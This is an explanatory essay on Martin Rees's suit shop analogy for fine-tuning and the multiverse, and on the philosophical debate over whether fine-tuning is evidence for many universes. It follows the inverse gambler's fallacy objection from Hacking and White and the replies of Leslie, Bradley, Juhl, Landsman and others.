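# Martin Rees's suit shop analogy for the multiverse

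## What Rees's analogy says and what it is meant to explain

The British astronomer Martin Rees uses the suit shop analogy to explain why the physics of our universe suits life as well as it does. A customer is lucky if a shop's only suit fits, but finding a suit that fits is unsurprising if the shop has a large stock. Many physicists hold that life would be impossible if certain constants or initial conditions of the universe were slightly different. They call this fine-tuning, though the term does not imply that anyone did the tuning. If ours is the only universe, its fitness for life looks like similar luck. Rees suggests that there may instead be a multiverse, a large collection of universes with different constants. A few of them would then probably allow life, and living things would find themselves in one of those few.

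The wording that critics usually quote comes from a talk Rees gave at Darwin College, Cambridge, on 26 April 2000. The published version, *Other Universes: A Scientific Perspective* (Rees 2003), compares the cosmos to a shop that sells ready-made clothes. When there is plenty of stock, Rees writes, "we're not surprised to find one suit that fits". In the same way, the features of our universe that look designed or fine-tuned should not surprise us if it is "selected from a multiverse". In this debate, "universe" means the region that came from our Big Bang, or a comparable region elsewhere. Rees does not use it to mean everything there is, since then there could be only one.

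### The six numbers

Rees had set out the case for fine-tuning a year earlier in a popular book, *Just Six Numbers* (1999). He picks out six quantities that together determine how a universe develops, and calls them a recipe. The descriptions below follow an extract from the book published by FirstScience. The figures for Ω and Λ are more recent and come from a 2018 chapter by Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio, *Fine-Tuning, Complexity, and Life in the Multiverse*.

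| Number | What it measures | What Rees expects if it were different |
|---|---|---|
| N, about 10^36 | The electrical force that holds atoms together, divided by the gravity between them | With a few zeros fewer, a small, short-lived universe with no creature larger than an insect |
| ε (epsilon), 0.007 | How firmly atomic nuclei hold together | No life at 0.006 or at 0.008 |
| Ω (omega), about 0.3 | The amount of matter, and so the pull of gravity against the expansion | Early collapse if too high, no galaxies if too low |
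| Λ (lambda), about 0.7 | The cosmological constant: the energy of empty space, which speeds up the expansion | No galaxies or stars if too large |
| Q, about 1/100,000 | The strength of the early ripples from which galaxies grew | No structure if much smaller, giant black holes if much larger |
| D, 3 | The number of dimensions of space | No life with two or four |

The second number describes the fusion of hydrogen into helium, which makes the Sun shine. A helium nucleus weighs 99.3 percent as much as the two protons and two neutrons that form it, and the missing 0.7 percent, or 0.007 of the mass, is released mainly as heat. This fraction depends on the strength of the force that binds nuclei. *Why is There Life?*, Lemley's profile of Rees for the magazine *Discover*, explains the two limits. At 0.006, the force would be too weak for a proton to bond to a neutron. That bond is the first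 step towards every heavier nucleus, so the universe would contain only hydrogen and there would be no chemistry. At 0.008, fusion would be so easy that no hydrogen would have survived the Big Bang. This is because slightly stronger nuclear forces would let two protons stick together directly, as Rees explains in *Numerical Coincidences and 'Tuning' in Cosmology* (2004).

That is a margin of about 14 percent either way, which is narrow but not tiny. Rees told Lemley that a change in any of the six "even to the tiniest degree" would rule out life, but his later work does not support a claim that strong. Livio and Rees say that gravity has to be very weak but needs no fine-tuning, and that a universe with gravity ten times weaker might be even more interesting than ours. They allow Q to range from about 10^−6 to 10^−4, a factor of a hundred, and call it not particularly finely tuned. Carbon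 and the heavier elements would be missing if the nuclear force were much weaker relative to the electromagnetic force, but they describe the necessary tuning as "not excessive".

Physicists usually test a constant by changing it while holding the others fixed. According to Scientific American's *Looking for Life in the Multiverse*, changes in other laws can sometimes offset a change in one, and the resulting universe may still be habitable. Habitable universes may therefore be less rare than tests of one constant at a time suggest. The article makes an exception for the cosmological constant, whose smallness it calls the most serious fine-tuning problem in theoretical physics.

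### Luck, providence or many universes

Rees sees three ways to respond to the tuning. One can put it down to happenstance, credit it to providence, or suppose that our universe is a favoured part of a multiverse. He prefers the last.

One form of happenstance would be that a final set of equations fixes every constant, so that nothing could have been otherwise. Rees replies that we could still wonder why those equations have complex consequences, because simple equations don't always have them. A short formula generates the endlessly intricate pattern called the Mandelbrot set, but many similar formulas generate dull patterns.

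The blunter form is that if the constants had been wrong we would not be here to discuss them, so there is nothing to explain. Rees answers with a story from the Canadian philosopher John Leslie. Fifty marksmen fire at you and all miss. You could not be pondering the matter if they had hit you, but you would still want to know why they missed. Rees concludes that "otherwise I would not be here" explains why you never observe your own execution, but not why you survived. The story appears in *Just Six Numbers*, in a passage that Deuce of Clubs' *Just Six Numbers and Our Cosmic Habitat* reproduces. Rees has kept using it, though by 2018 he had changed the fifty marksmen to a dozen bullets.

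Providence is the old argument from design. William Paley, an English clergyman writing two centuries ago, argued that the eye implies a creator just as a watch implies a watchmaker. Darwin's theory undercut this reasoning about living things, which adapt to their surroundings. But as Rees points out, living things cannot change the laws that govern stars and atoms, so evolution cannot have fitted those laws to life. The physicist-theologian John Polkinghorne could therefore revive Paley's reasoning and apply it to physics. Rees does not argue against this response. He offers the multiverse to readers who do not believe in design but still think the tuning needs an explanation.

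### The parts of the analogy

The shop's stock stands for the multiverse, and each suit stands for one universe. A suit's size stands for that universe's set of constants. The customer stands for life, or observers, and a suit fits if its universe is habitable. The customer's measurements stand for whatever life requires, such as stars that burn long enough and atoms that can form complicated molecules.

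Rees introduces the shop as a replacement for Paley's watchmaker, but a bespoke tailor makes the contrast clearer because the trade is the same. The tailor measures the customer and cuts a single suit to match, so the fit is intended. The shop's suits are made without the customer's measurements, and one fits because the rack holds many sizes. This explanation depends on the shop also stocking suits that would not fit, and so Rees has to suppose that most universes are "stillborn or sterile", as he puts it in the FirstScience extract.

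The customer's search for a suit has no obvious counterpart in the multiverse. A customer exists before the purchase and rejects suits that do not fit, but observers do not exist before their universe or choose it from among others. Rees writes that our universe is "selected" without saying who or what selects it.

### How the wording changed

Rees has told the story in several ways. Over lunch with Lemley, he spoke of a "ready-made clothes shop". He said that with many universes, each with its own numbers, there will be one whose numbers suit life, and "We are in that one." This version separates two claims that the Darwin College version combines, that a suitable universe exists and that it is ours. *Just six numbers* (2018), an Open University page under Rees's name that reports what he told the programme *Final Frontier*, focuses on the first claim. With many Big Bangs, the tuning should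 be right in some of them, just as a shop will have one suit in stock that fits.

In *Many Universes?*, an essay for the website Edge, Rees (2002) writes that "the 'ready made clothes shop' analogy can already be checked", but he never describes a shop in the essay. Much of the text matches the Darwin College talk almost word for word, so the description was probably lost in editing. Rees removed the shop altogether from his 2004 paper. He kept the sentence about a universe "selected from a multiverse", but wrote about checking whether anthropic selection is a tenable explanation instead of checking the analogy. He also dropped providence as a possible explanation, leaving happenstance and the multiverse.

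In the FirstScience extract from the book, Rees makes his argument without the suit shop analogy. He asks whether the tuning is a brute fact or the work of "a benign Creator", and answers that it is neither. He suggests instead that infinitely many other universes may exist with different numbers, and that we could have emerged only in one "with the 'right' combination".

Rees credits an earlier version of the idea to the astronomer Fred Hoyle, who had noticed that the balance of carbon and oxygen in the universe depends on the exact energy levels of their nuclei. Hoyle suggested that these levels might differ from place to place, and that creatures like us could live only where the levels happened to be right. He had in mind different parts of one universe, but Rees thinks these regions would have to be far larger than anything telescopes can see, and perhaps whole universes.

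Rees's recent statements make the same argument without the suit shop. Livio and Rees write that the constants may be random, with different values in different universes, so selection may be the only explanation some of them will ever have. In *The multiverse*, an article for general readers, Rees (2023) again contrasts a lucky coincidence with a multiverse. He writes that most of the multiverse "might be wholly unsuitable for life", but that a few universes should, statistically, be friendly to it. How unusual ours is would depend on the probability of each combination of constants, which he calls "a can of worms that we can't yet open".

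### The reasoning behind it

Without the clothes, the argument has three premises:

1. Many universes exist.
2. Their constants vary widely enough for some of them to be habitable.
3. Observers can find themselves only in habitable universes.

From these it is supposed to follow that we should not be surprised to find our own universe habitable.

A little arithmetic shows how the first two premises work together. Suppose that each universe has the same chance *p* of being habitable, independently of the rest. The chance that a given universe is barren is 1 − *p*. The chance that all of *k* universes are barren is (1 − *p*)^*k*. So the chance that at least one is habitable is

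1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is one in a thousand, the chance is 0.001 with one universe, 0.63 with 1,000, and 0.993 with 5,000. When *p* is small, it takes about 3/*p* universes to bring the chance to 95 percent.

The real numbers could be far more extreme. Rees reports that a naive estimate makes the cosmological constant at least 10^120 times larger than it could be in our universe. If all the values in between are equally likely, the chance of a suitable one is 1 in 10^120, and a well-stocked shop would need some 3 × 10^120 suits. Livio and Rees mention that string theory, an attempt to unify gravity with the rest of physics, seems to permit about 10^500 different states of empty space. If some process turned all of these into actual universes, there would be more than enough. This is a large part of why physicists who worry about the cosmological constant take the multiverse seriously,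 though it is far from certain that string theory permits so many states or that such a process exists.

The analogy needs the second premise as much as the first. A shop with ten thousand suits in one size is no better for most customers than a shop with one suit. Rees makes this point in *Just Six Numbers*. If a final theory dictated the same six numbers everywhere, he argues, the other universes would be replicas of ours and the tuning would be "no less a mystery". The formula treats the universes as independent, but in this case they would all be habitable or all be barren, so the chance of getting a habitable one would stay at *p* however large *k* became.

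The third premise describes a selection effect, in which the way an observation is made limits what can be observed. Livio and Rees illustrate it with an example they trace to the physicist Leonard Susskind. Suppose you wake up and wonder what you are. You can rule out being an insect, even though some 10^19 insects are alive at any time, because insects do not wonder what they are. Only a small part of the animal kingdom can ask the question. Similarly, even if nearly all universes are barren, nobody exists in a barren one to observe it.

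Rees relies on the same selection effect as the blunt reply he rejected with the firing squad analogy, but he combines it with a large stock of varied universes. In his view, with enough of them, observers were almost bound to exist somewhere, and the selection effect is needed only to explain why they see a habitable universe around them. If there were only one universe, the selection effect would leave it a matter of luck that any observers exist.

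### Two claims in one analogy

The analogy can support two different claims. The first is that if there is a multiverse, the constants of our universe are no surprise, just as a well-fitting suit is no surprise to a customer who can see how big the shop is. The second is that we can infer a multiverse from the constants, as someone who has only a well-fitting suit might conclude that the shop must be enormous.

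Evidence supports a hypothesis when it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if the hypothesis is false. Wet pavements support the hypothesis that it has rained, because pavements are more often wet after rain than in dry weather.

So the inference requires our evidence to be more likely given a multiverse than given a single universe; an absence of surprise is not enough. The formula alone does not establish this, because it gives the probability that at least one universe is habitable, not the probability that ours is. The philosophers Ian Hacking and Roger White have argued that moving from the first to the second is a fallacy.

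Rees's sentence about the shop makes only the conditional claim, but he clearly also wants to infer from fine-tuning that there are many universes. The heading of the relevant part of his Edge essay calls fine-tuning "A Motivation For Suspecting That Our 'Universe' Is One Of Many". *Six pillars of cosmic wisdom*, Pasachoff's review of *Just Six Numbers*, quotes him as concluding that "the apparent 'tuning' intimates" that the universe we observe is one part of an ensemble.

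Rees does not rely on the analogy alone. Livio and Rees stress that physicists did not invent multiverse models simply to remove the puzzle of fine-tuning. Some versions of inflation, the theory that the early universe briefly grew extremely fast, imply that Big Bangs keep happening. If such a theory explained things we can measure well enough to be trusted, Rees would believe what it implied about universes we cannot see. When a panel at Stanford was asked whether its members would bet their goldfish, their dog or their life on the multiverse, Rees said he was almost ready to bet his dog.

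The philosopher D. H. Mellor, who gave the other main talk at Darwin College, accepts that there could be scientific evidence for theories of this kind. In *Too Many Universes* (2003), he denies that our universe's fitness for life adds to that evidence. He also rejects the conditional claim, arguing that other universes would not make the tuning of this one any less surprising.

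## The inverse gambler's fallacy: some suit fits, or this one does

Hacking (1987) argued in *The inverse gambler's fallacy* that inferring a multiverse from the constants of our universe can be a mistake about probability. In his example, a gambler enters a room as someone is about to roll two dice. A bystander offers a bet on how many rolls there have already been that night, and the gambler asks to see the next roll first. It is a double six, so the gambler decides that there must have been quite a few rolls before it.

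The chance of a double six on this roll is 1 in 36, whether it is the first roll of the night or the hundredth, so seeing one gives no information about earlier rolls. The chance of at least one double six in a session does rise with the number of rolls, from about 3 percent with one roll to 51 percent with 25 and 94 percent with 100. But the gambler learned that this particular roll was a double six, not just that one turned up at some point. The ordinary gambler's fallacy is to think that a double six is due after a long run of bad rolls. Hacking's gambler makes the same error in reverse, reasoning from the outcome to the rolls before it.

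Hacking traced the error to a loose description of the evidence, in a passage that Bostrom (2002) quotes in *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology*. In his example, John, an excellent swimmer, drowns in Lake Ontario while a hurricane ravages the Gulf of Mexico. It follows that John drowned in either the lake or the Gulf, and the hurricane might well be the best explanation of someone's drowning in one of those two places. But it is absurd to explain John's death this way, because we know he drowned in the lake. Hacking concluded that we must explain the most specific version of what we know, not a weaker statement that follows from it.

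### Wheeler's universes and Carter's

Hacking was writing about the argument from design and the usual reply to it, which van Brakel (1988) sums up in *Is Our Universe a Mere Fluke?* as the claim that unusual things do occur by chance. Its proponents often add that there were a great many chances. Hacking criticized a version of this reply based on a model by the physicist John Wheeler, in which universes follow one another in time. Each begins with a big bang and ends in a big crunch, then bounces into the next, and the constants are reset at random each time. Our universe is then like one roll of the dice in a very long series, and the number of earlier rolls had no effect on how it came out.

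Hacking exempted from the charge of fallacy the hypothesis that all possible universes exist, which he ascribed to the physicist Brandon Carter. Under that hypothesis, our universe exists since it is possible, and we could only have observed an orderly one. In this reasoning, Hacking wrote, "nothing is left to chance". Wheeler's shop would make one suit at a time in a random size and scrap it before making the next, while Carter's would stock every possible size at once.

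Bostrom thinks Hacking is probably alone in holding that the explanation works for Carter's universes and fails for Wheeler's. If each cycle has the same chance of producing a universe like ours, the probability that Wheeler's sequence contains one gets closer to 1 as the number of cycles grows, and it is 1 if there are infinitely many. It would be odd if the explanation failed completely when that probability was 0.999 and worked perfectly when it was 1.

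van Brakel makes a related point with a story about a deity called Kwoth, who makes universes by drawing particles from an urn. Drawing one at a time is slow, so one day Kwoth uses all her very many hands and draws from many identical urns at once. The universes now exist together instead of in sequence, but they come from the same chance process as before.

### White's calculation

Bostrom would settle the matter by accepting the explanation in both cases. White (2000), in *Fine-tuning and multiple universes*, rejects it in both, using a simple model. Suppose that a big bang has *n* equally likely outcomes, T₁ to Tₙ. Each is a complete set of constants and initial conditions, and only T₁ allows life. Let α be a name for our universe, meaning this very one, whatever constants it happened to get. White then distinguishes three statements:

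- **E**, the this-universe evidence: α has T₁, so our own universe allows life.
- **E′**, the some-universe evidence: at least one universe has T₁.
- **M**, the multiverse hypothesis: there are many universes.

More universes make E′ more likely, by the formula for at least one success. They do nothing for E. White compares big bangs to independent rolls of a die, so the chance that α gets T₁ is 1/*n* however many other universes there are. Writing P(E | M) for the probability of E if M is true, and ¬M for "M is false":

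P(E′ | M) > P(E′ | ¬M), but P(E | M) = P(E | ¬M) = 1/*n*

An example with *n* = 1,000 shows how much this matters. It compares 5,000 universes with one, and the two hypotheses start out equally probable. In each row below, the probability of M after the evidence is then the first figure divided by the sum of the first two.

| Evidence | Its probability with 5,000 universes | Its probability with one universe | Resulting probability of M |
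|---|---|---|---|
| E′: some universe allows life | 0.993 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| E: our universe allows life | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.5 |

So someone who knows only E′ should be nearly certain that there is a multiverse, while someone who knows E should be as unsure as before.

If our universe allows life, then some universe does, so E entails E′. Since E′ strongly supports M, one might naturally reply that E must support M too.

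White answers with the total evidence requirement, the rule that we must judge a hypothesis on everything we know and not on a weaker part of it. Suppose White feels sick today, and someone suggests that Adam got drunk last night. White objects that Adam's drinking would not make White sick. The other person replies that it would make it more likely that *someone* in the room feels sick, and White does. This bad reasoning has the same form as the inference from E through E′ to M, and it works only by ignoring who is sick. Goff quotes the example in *Is Fine-Tuning Evidence for a Multiverse?*, a recent defence of White's argument.

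E is E′ plus the information that α is habitable. If there is only one universe, that information adds nothing, because no other universe could have been the habitable one. If there are 5,000, about five will be habitable, and the chance that α is among them is only about 1 in 1,000. The information therefore counts against M by a factor of about 993, exactly the factor by which E′ counted in its favour.

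Bostrom finds it suspicious that, given that some universe is habitable, learning that it is ours should count against M, while learning that it is any other universe would count for M. We are in this universe and not another, but we could not be in it unless it were habitable, so he doesn't think our being here justifies treating it differently.

White's model does treat α differently from the other universes, though. It assumes that α exists whether or not M is true, while the others exist only if M is true. Learning that one of the others is habitable would therefore show that there is more than one universe. So the arithmetic is right, but the assumption that α existed on either hypothesis, with its constants yet to be set, is doubtful.

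Bostrom also questions the comparison to independent dice rolls. In models based on inflation, universes form out of a shared background space, so the constants of one could carry information about the process that made the others. That is a fair point about the physics, but it supports the inference only if our constants are evidence of how many universes the process made, and not just of what they are like.

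Philosophers have also disputed the total evidence requirement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fine-Tuning*, Peter Epstein argued in 2017 that we should reject it in cases of this kind, and Paul Draper, Martin Barrett and Elliott Sober defended it in 2020. It would be hard to give up in general, since one could support countless hypotheses besides Adam's drinking by forgetting the right details. A more common response is to keep the requirement and argue that E leaves out something else we know, which is that we could not have observed a barren universe.

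### Could our universe have been a different size?

White's argument also applies to Carter, whom Hacking had exempted. If all *n* outcomes exist somewhere, E′ is certain, but the chance that α in particular got T₁ is still 1/*n*. Similarly, a shop with every size is sure to have yours, but that doesn't make any given suit more likely to fit you.

Hacking's reasoning would fail if a universe could not have had different constants. "This suit" might mean a particular garment, which the tailor could have cut larger or smaller, or it might mean "the 40 regular", which a shop with every size is certain to have. If our universe is by definition the one with T₁, then the more universes there are, the more likely it is that ours exists. Rodney Holder took this view in 2002. Neil Manson and Michael Thrush made the weaker claim in 2003 that Hacking and White had not defended their assumption that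 our universe might have had other constants.

One of Goff's two replies is that the argument would no longer be about life. If the constants had been T₆, which doesn't allow life, the existence of many universes would have made that outcome more likely too, so a universe without life would support M just as well as one with life. Cory Juhl, who accepts an argument of this kind, concedes that fine-tuning as such plays no part in it.

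Goff's other reply draws on physics. In the multiverse that cosmologists take most seriously, each universe is a bubble, a region of space where rapid inflation has stopped, and random processes in that region settle its constants. It is therefore natural to say that the same region could have ended up with different constants. If the constants instead determined which universe it was, two bubbles with the same constants would be a single universe, even though they are in different places. This seems to me the right reading of "this universe" in an inflationary model, but a different kind of multiverse might need another.

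### Improbable and surprising

The second half of White's paper addresses an argument that does not rely on E′. Its supporters, including John Leslie and Peter van Inwagen, distinguish improbable events from surprising ones. Any particular sequence of 100 coin tosses has a probability of about 1 in 10^30, but a jumble of heads and tails needs no explanation, while 100 heads in a row does. Similarly, they say, a universe containing only chaotic light would be improbable but unsurprising, while a universe fit for life is surprising and calls for an explanation. A multiverse is one proposed explanation.

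Bostrom reports an example from van Inwagen in which you must draw one straw from a bundle of 1,048,576. Unless you draw the shortest, someone will kill you before you can notice. You draw the shortest. Van Inwagen thinks it would be silly to say merely that you had to draw some straw or other. He thinks you should conclude that an unknown benefactor rigged the draw.

White can grant that fine-tuning is surprising. A surprising outcome supports a hypothesis only if the hypothesis makes that outcome more likely. You are more likely to toss 100 heads if your coin is biased, but not if a thousand people are tossing fair coins in other rooms. Likewise, a benefactor makes you more likely to draw the shortest straw, but other prisoners drawing from their own bundles do not. If our universe's fitness for life is surprising in this way, that may be a reason to suspect design. It doesn't support the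 hypothesis that there are many universes, because the existence of others doesn't change the probability that ours permits life.

### The suit in front of the customer

Landsman (2015), in *The Fine-Tuning Argument*, applies Hacking's objection to Rees's shop. A large stock explains why some suit in the shop fits the customer, but Landsman says we need to explain why "the one he happens to be standing in front of does". If the customer walks in blindfolded and stops at a random hanger, the chance of a fit depends on the mix of sizes, not on how many suits there are. Landsman treats Leslie's firing squad the same way, arguing that a prisoner's chance of survival does not depend on how many other prisoners face execution that day.

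Landsman accepts that a multiverse makes life more likely in *some* universe. He argues that to conclude it also makes life more likely in *this* universe, one has to count any universe with the same properties as ours as our own. The selection effect may suggest that step but does not imply it, and he thinks the step is wrong.

Rees's customer, however, can search the rail, so a large stock improves the odds of finding a suit that fits. The analogy seems convincing partly because we imagine this search without noticing it. Landsman's version removes the search, so the large stock no longer explains why the suit fits.

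### Evidence from physics

Even if this objection is right, there may still be many universes. Hacking's gambler may be right that the dice have been rolling all night, and a scoresheet on the wall could prove it, but the double six isn't a reason to think so.

For the multiverse, that kind of evidence would have to come from physics. Landsman allows that some combination of string theory and inflation might imply many universes, though he calls both theories highly speculative. Goff points out that they would also have to imply the right kind of multiverse. Inflation could produce endless bubbles that all have the same one of string theory's many possible sets of constants, like a huge shop that stocks only one size of suit. No direct observation favours varied bubbles over identical ones, and physicists take varied bubbles seriously partly because they seem to explain fine-tuning. If White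 is right, physicists cannot use that reason, and the case for variety has to come from elsewhere in physics.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that such a case would be hard to test, because a theory in which conditions differ so much between universes makes few definite predictions about ours. But if strong independent evidence did turn up, further attempts to explain why our universe is fit for life would probably seem futile. According to Goff, White accepts that a multiverse of the right kind would undermine the fine-tuning argument if we had other grounds for believing in it. White denies only that the tuning can supply those grounds.

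## Whether observers are selected as a customer selects a suit

John Leslie objected in 1988 that Hacking's story about the gambler has no selection effect. The gambler would have seen the next roll whatever it was, but we could not have seen a universe unfit for life. Schell (2014), in *Cosmological Fine-Tuning and the Inverse Gambler's Fallacy*, recounts how Leslie changed the story. The gambler now waits outside, and someone opens the door only when a double six comes up. Once inside, this gambler has evidence of earlier rolls, because a double six was unlikely on the first.

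Rees's customer can search the rail until a suit fits. Some replies to White depend on whether anything like this search matches observers with universes. Most rely instead on the claim that our universe is more likely to exist if there are many universes.

### Two ways to wake Jane

P. J. McGrath independently made the same complaint as Leslie, with a story about a sleeper whom Goff (2024) calls Jane. Some players are each about to roll a pair of dice once, and Jane doesn't know how many players there are. She takes a nap, and someone will wake her if and only if at least one player rolls a double six. The chance that she is woken is 1/36, or 0.028, with one player and 1 − (35/36)^36, or 0.64, with 36 players. If Jane thought before her nap that one player and 36 players were equally likely, she should be about 96 percent sure on waking that there are 36.

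White replied with a different version of the nap example, in which there may be many sleepers. Each has a partner who rolls two dice, and each wakes only if her own partner rolls a double six. Jane's chance of waking is 1/36 however many other pairs there are, so her waking is no evidence about their number.

In both stories, Jane can wake only to a double six. White calls this the mere selection effect. In McGrath's story, Jane also wakes if anyone rolls a double six. White calls this the converse selection effect, and denies that it holds for universes. If it did, *we* would exist if any universe were fit for life. White thinks that would make sense if we had once been disembodied spirits searching the multiverse for a habitable universe.

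McGrath's story is like a shop with one customer, who is free to try every suit. A larger stock improves that customer's chances of finding one that fits. White's story is like a shop with as many customers as suits, where an assistant hands each customer one suit at random. With a larger stock, more people leave with a suit that fits, but no one's chances improve.

One objection is that White's Jane already exists before her partner rolls the dice, whereas we did not exist before our universe. Goff has often heard this objection in conversation, and answers it with a story about fertility treatment. A doctor having a breakdown rolled dice and would fertilise the egg that became Jane only on a double six. Jane learns this as an adult and concludes that many other doctors must have done the same with other eggs. She is plainly wrong, even though she would not have existed if the dice had fallen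 differently.

Jane could reasonably infer many rolls if the doctor might have kept rolling for the same egg. But the equivalent would be many attempts at setting our own universe's constants, not many universes. The story shows that White's point doesn't require Jane to exist before the roll, but it does assume that her egg was in the clinic whatever the other doctors were doing. Some of White's critics reject the equivalent assumption about our universe.

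### One urn or two

In *Multiple Universes and Observation Selection Effects*, Bradley (2009) agrees with Hacking that the gambler's inference is a fallacy but disagrees about why. Hacking blamed the step from "this roll was a double six" to "some roll was". But McGrath's Jane also knows that one particular roll was a double six, and her inference is good. Bradley attributes the difference to how each observer got the evidence. The physicist Arthur Eddington made the same point with a fishing net. If the net can't hold fish shorter than six inches, a catch of long fish is poor evidence that the lake has no short ones.

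Bradley models our situation with an urn. A coin toss decides whether it holds one ball or two, and a further toss for each ball decides whether that ball is big or small. Small balls stand for habitable universes. Someone opens a hole that only a small ball can pass through, and a small ball comes out. The chance of this was 1/2 with one ball in the urn and 3/4 with two, so the probability that there are two balls rises from 1/2 to

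0.75 / (0.75 + 0.5) = 0.6

If the hole had been wide enough for either size and a random ball had come out, the chance of a small one would have been 1/2 whether there were one ball or two, so the probability of two balls would have stayed at 1/2. With the narrow hole, the effect is larger when small balls are rarer. If each ball has a chance *b* of being small, the probability of two balls after the draw is (2 − *b*)/(3 − *b*), which approaches 2/3 as *b* approaches zero. If the choice is between one ball and a thousand, the probability of the larger number can go much higher.

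Landsman objects that the second ball belongs in an urn of its own. Friederich (2018) develops this objection in *Reconsidering the Inverse Gambler's Fallacy Charge Against the Fine-Tuning Argument*, where the holes are as narrow as before but the observer can draw from only one fixed urn. That urn yields a small ball half the time, whether or not there is another urn. The draw therefore leaves the probability of two balls at 1/2, even though only a small ball could have come out.

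In a footnote, Bradley mentions a similar procedure that picks one object at random and reports nothing if the object lacks the right property. Bradley admits that this procedure is biased but says it gives no information about how many objects there are, and dismisses it as an implausible model of how we come to observe our universe. Landsman and White think it is the right model, and most of the dispute is about this disagreement. Bradley's urn is the right model only if we could have turned up in whichever universe was habitable. The fact that we can observe only habitable universes isn't enough.

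### Could we have lived in another universe?

Friederich traces the disagreement between Bradley and Landsman to this question. Bradley's urn analogy rests on the assumption that we could have lived in any habitable universe, just as any small ball could have come out of the urn, whereas Landsman's rests on the assumption that we could have lived only in this one.

Bradley defends the first assumption by asking what your existence requires. It might require a planet with water and a species with a certain history, the particular matter in your brain, or some simple property that nobody can analyse further. Any of these could have occurred in another universe, and each extra universe slightly raises the chance that they occur somewhere. Some philosophers, following Saul Kripke, hold that you could not have had different parents. Even then, you could have existed in another universe, because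 your parents, and theirs, might have existed there too.

White points out that a large enough multiverse may contain another universe exactly like ours, but the people in it would not be us, so no description of a universe guarantees that we are there. Bradley accepts this but denies that the inference needs a guarantee. Suppose McGrath's Jane can wake only once. If she wakes to one player's double six, she could still have woken to another's instead.

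Landsman agrees with the physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki that we do not exist separately from our physical description, so there is no extra "us" that could have ended up somewhere else. This is a good reply to anyone who believes in White's floating spirits, but it may not help White. If a physical description is all there is to us, our existence requires only that something meet the description, and more universes make that more likely.

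Metaphysics doesn't seem to settle the matter. Bradley makes a reasonable case that we *could* have existed elsewhere, but the strength of the evidence depends on how likely that was. If it takes a very particular history to produce any one of us, a second habitable universe would almost certainly have produced other people.

### Evidence from existing at all

Some of White's critics think the inference works even if we could have lived only in this universe. They treat our existence as evidence, a step Elliott Sober argued against. He reasoned that since we could not have observed a barren universe, observing a habitable one is certain on every hypothesis and supports none of them. Palonen (2009), in *Bayesian considerations on the multiverse explanation of cosmic fine-tuning*, answers with a blindfolded prisoner who survives an execution. The prisoner knows there are two firing squads,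 one with two marksmen and one with a thousand. By Sober's reasoning, survival is no reason to think the smaller squad fired, which is hard to believe. According to Bradley, Sober later gave up this position.

In *Finetuning, many worlds, and the 'inverse gambler's fallacy'* (2005), Juhl agrees with Hacking that some inferences to many universes are fallacious, but denies that the inference from fine-tuning is one of them. As Schell explains, Juhl and Bradley both reason that White's calculation works only if our universe, α, is equally likely to exist whether there is one universe or many. Bradley once called the stronger assumption, that α was bound to exist either way, "chauvinism of the highest order".

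Suppose instead that there are *k* possible universes, and that *m* of them, selected at random, exist. The chance that α is among them is *m*/*k*, so α is 5,000 times as likely to exist if there are 5,000 universes as if there is one. Its chance of being habitable if it exists is the same either way, so it is also 5,000 times as likely to exist and be habitable. This reply does not depend on whether we could have lived elsewhere.

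Bradley illustrates it with another case about dice and sleepers. A million people are each paired with one possible roll. If the experimenters roll the dice once, they take only the person paired with that roll to the lab. If they roll a million times, they take everyone. Each person in the lab then naps and wakes only if his or her own roll is a double six. You find yourself in the lab, take a nap and wake up. The double six is no evidence of how many rolls there were, since its chance was 1/36 either way, but you were a million times more likely to be in the lab if there were a million rolls. Likewise, if White's shop sends out one invitation for each suit in stock, a customer gets evidence of a large stock from being invited, not from finding that the suit fits.

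The argument no longer depends on fine-tuning, as Bradley concedes. Schell calls this the promiscuity objection. If every possible set of constants allowed life, α would still be 5,000 times more likely to exist with 5,000 universes than with one, so its inhabitants could infer a multiverse before doing any physics. Friederich notes that White can also reply that we need to explain our universe's fitness for life rather than its existence. So even if Juhl and Bradley are right about existence, they have not successfully defended Rees's argument, which starts from the six numbers.

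Goff goes further and denies that α's existence is evidence at all. He supposes that α is the universe it is because of a bare "thisness", which philosophers call a haecceity, and not because of its properties. There are infinitely many possible haecceities, so the chance that α's is among any finite number of actual ones is 1/∞, whether there is one universe or a trillion. This is less convincing than the promiscuity objection. If there are *k* possible universes, the chance that α exists is 1/*k* with one actual universe and 5,000/*k* with 5,000, so the second chance remains 5,000 times the first even as both shrink towards zero.

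Goff's argument that our own bubble could have had other constants is stronger. He cites a 2020 survey by Neil Manson in which most cosmologists who took a side agreed that our universe's constants could have been different, though many found phrases like "this very universe" obscure. If the majority is right, our universe might have been barren, but it doesn't follow that we could not have lived in another region that could support life.

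### Reasoning as a random observer

Schell tries to keep fine-tuning in the argument without deciding whether we could have lived elsewhere, using Nick Bostrom's self-sampling assumption. Under this assumption, you should reason as if you were randomly selected from all observers, or from some suitable class of them.

In one of Bostrom's examples, God tosses a fair coin and creates three people in separate rooms. If the coin lands heads, two have black beards and one has a white beard, and if it lands tails, one has a black beard and two have white ones. If you are one of these people and find that your beard is black, your probability for heads should rise from 1/2 to 2/3, because two thirds of the people see a black beard after heads and only one third do after tails. This reasoning doesn't assume that you existed before your beard and might have received another.

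Schell applies this to universes by treating all possible universes alike, as Juhl does, and assuming at first that every habitable universe has the same expected number of observers. A random observer, if there is one, is then no more likely to see a universe exactly like ours in a multiverse than in a single universe. The number of universes affects only the chance that there are any observers. If each universe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing observers, our evidence favours 5,000 universes over one by a factor of 993. White allowed the same factor for the bare fact that some universe is habitable. If every universe contained observers, the factor would be 1, so this version avoids the promiscuity objection.

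This argument depends on its assumptions, however. If α is bound to exist, as in White's model, the same rule makes our evidence count *against* the multiverse, by a factor of about five with these figures. This is because a random observer must be in α if there is only one universe, but would probably be somewhere else if there were several inhabited ones. Finding ourselves in a universe with our constants could also count against a multiverse if such universes had far fewer observers than other habitable ones.

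Palonen rejects self-sampling as inconsistent. In Palonen's version of the beard story, heads produces two people with black beards and two with red ones, while tails produces ten with black beards. Palonen calculates the probability of having a black beard as 7/4, which is impossible. But this calculation uses a revised rule that Bostrom developed later. Under the simpler rule that Schell uses, the probability is 1/2 after heads and 1 after tails, or 3/4 overall, so the inconsistency doesn't arise.

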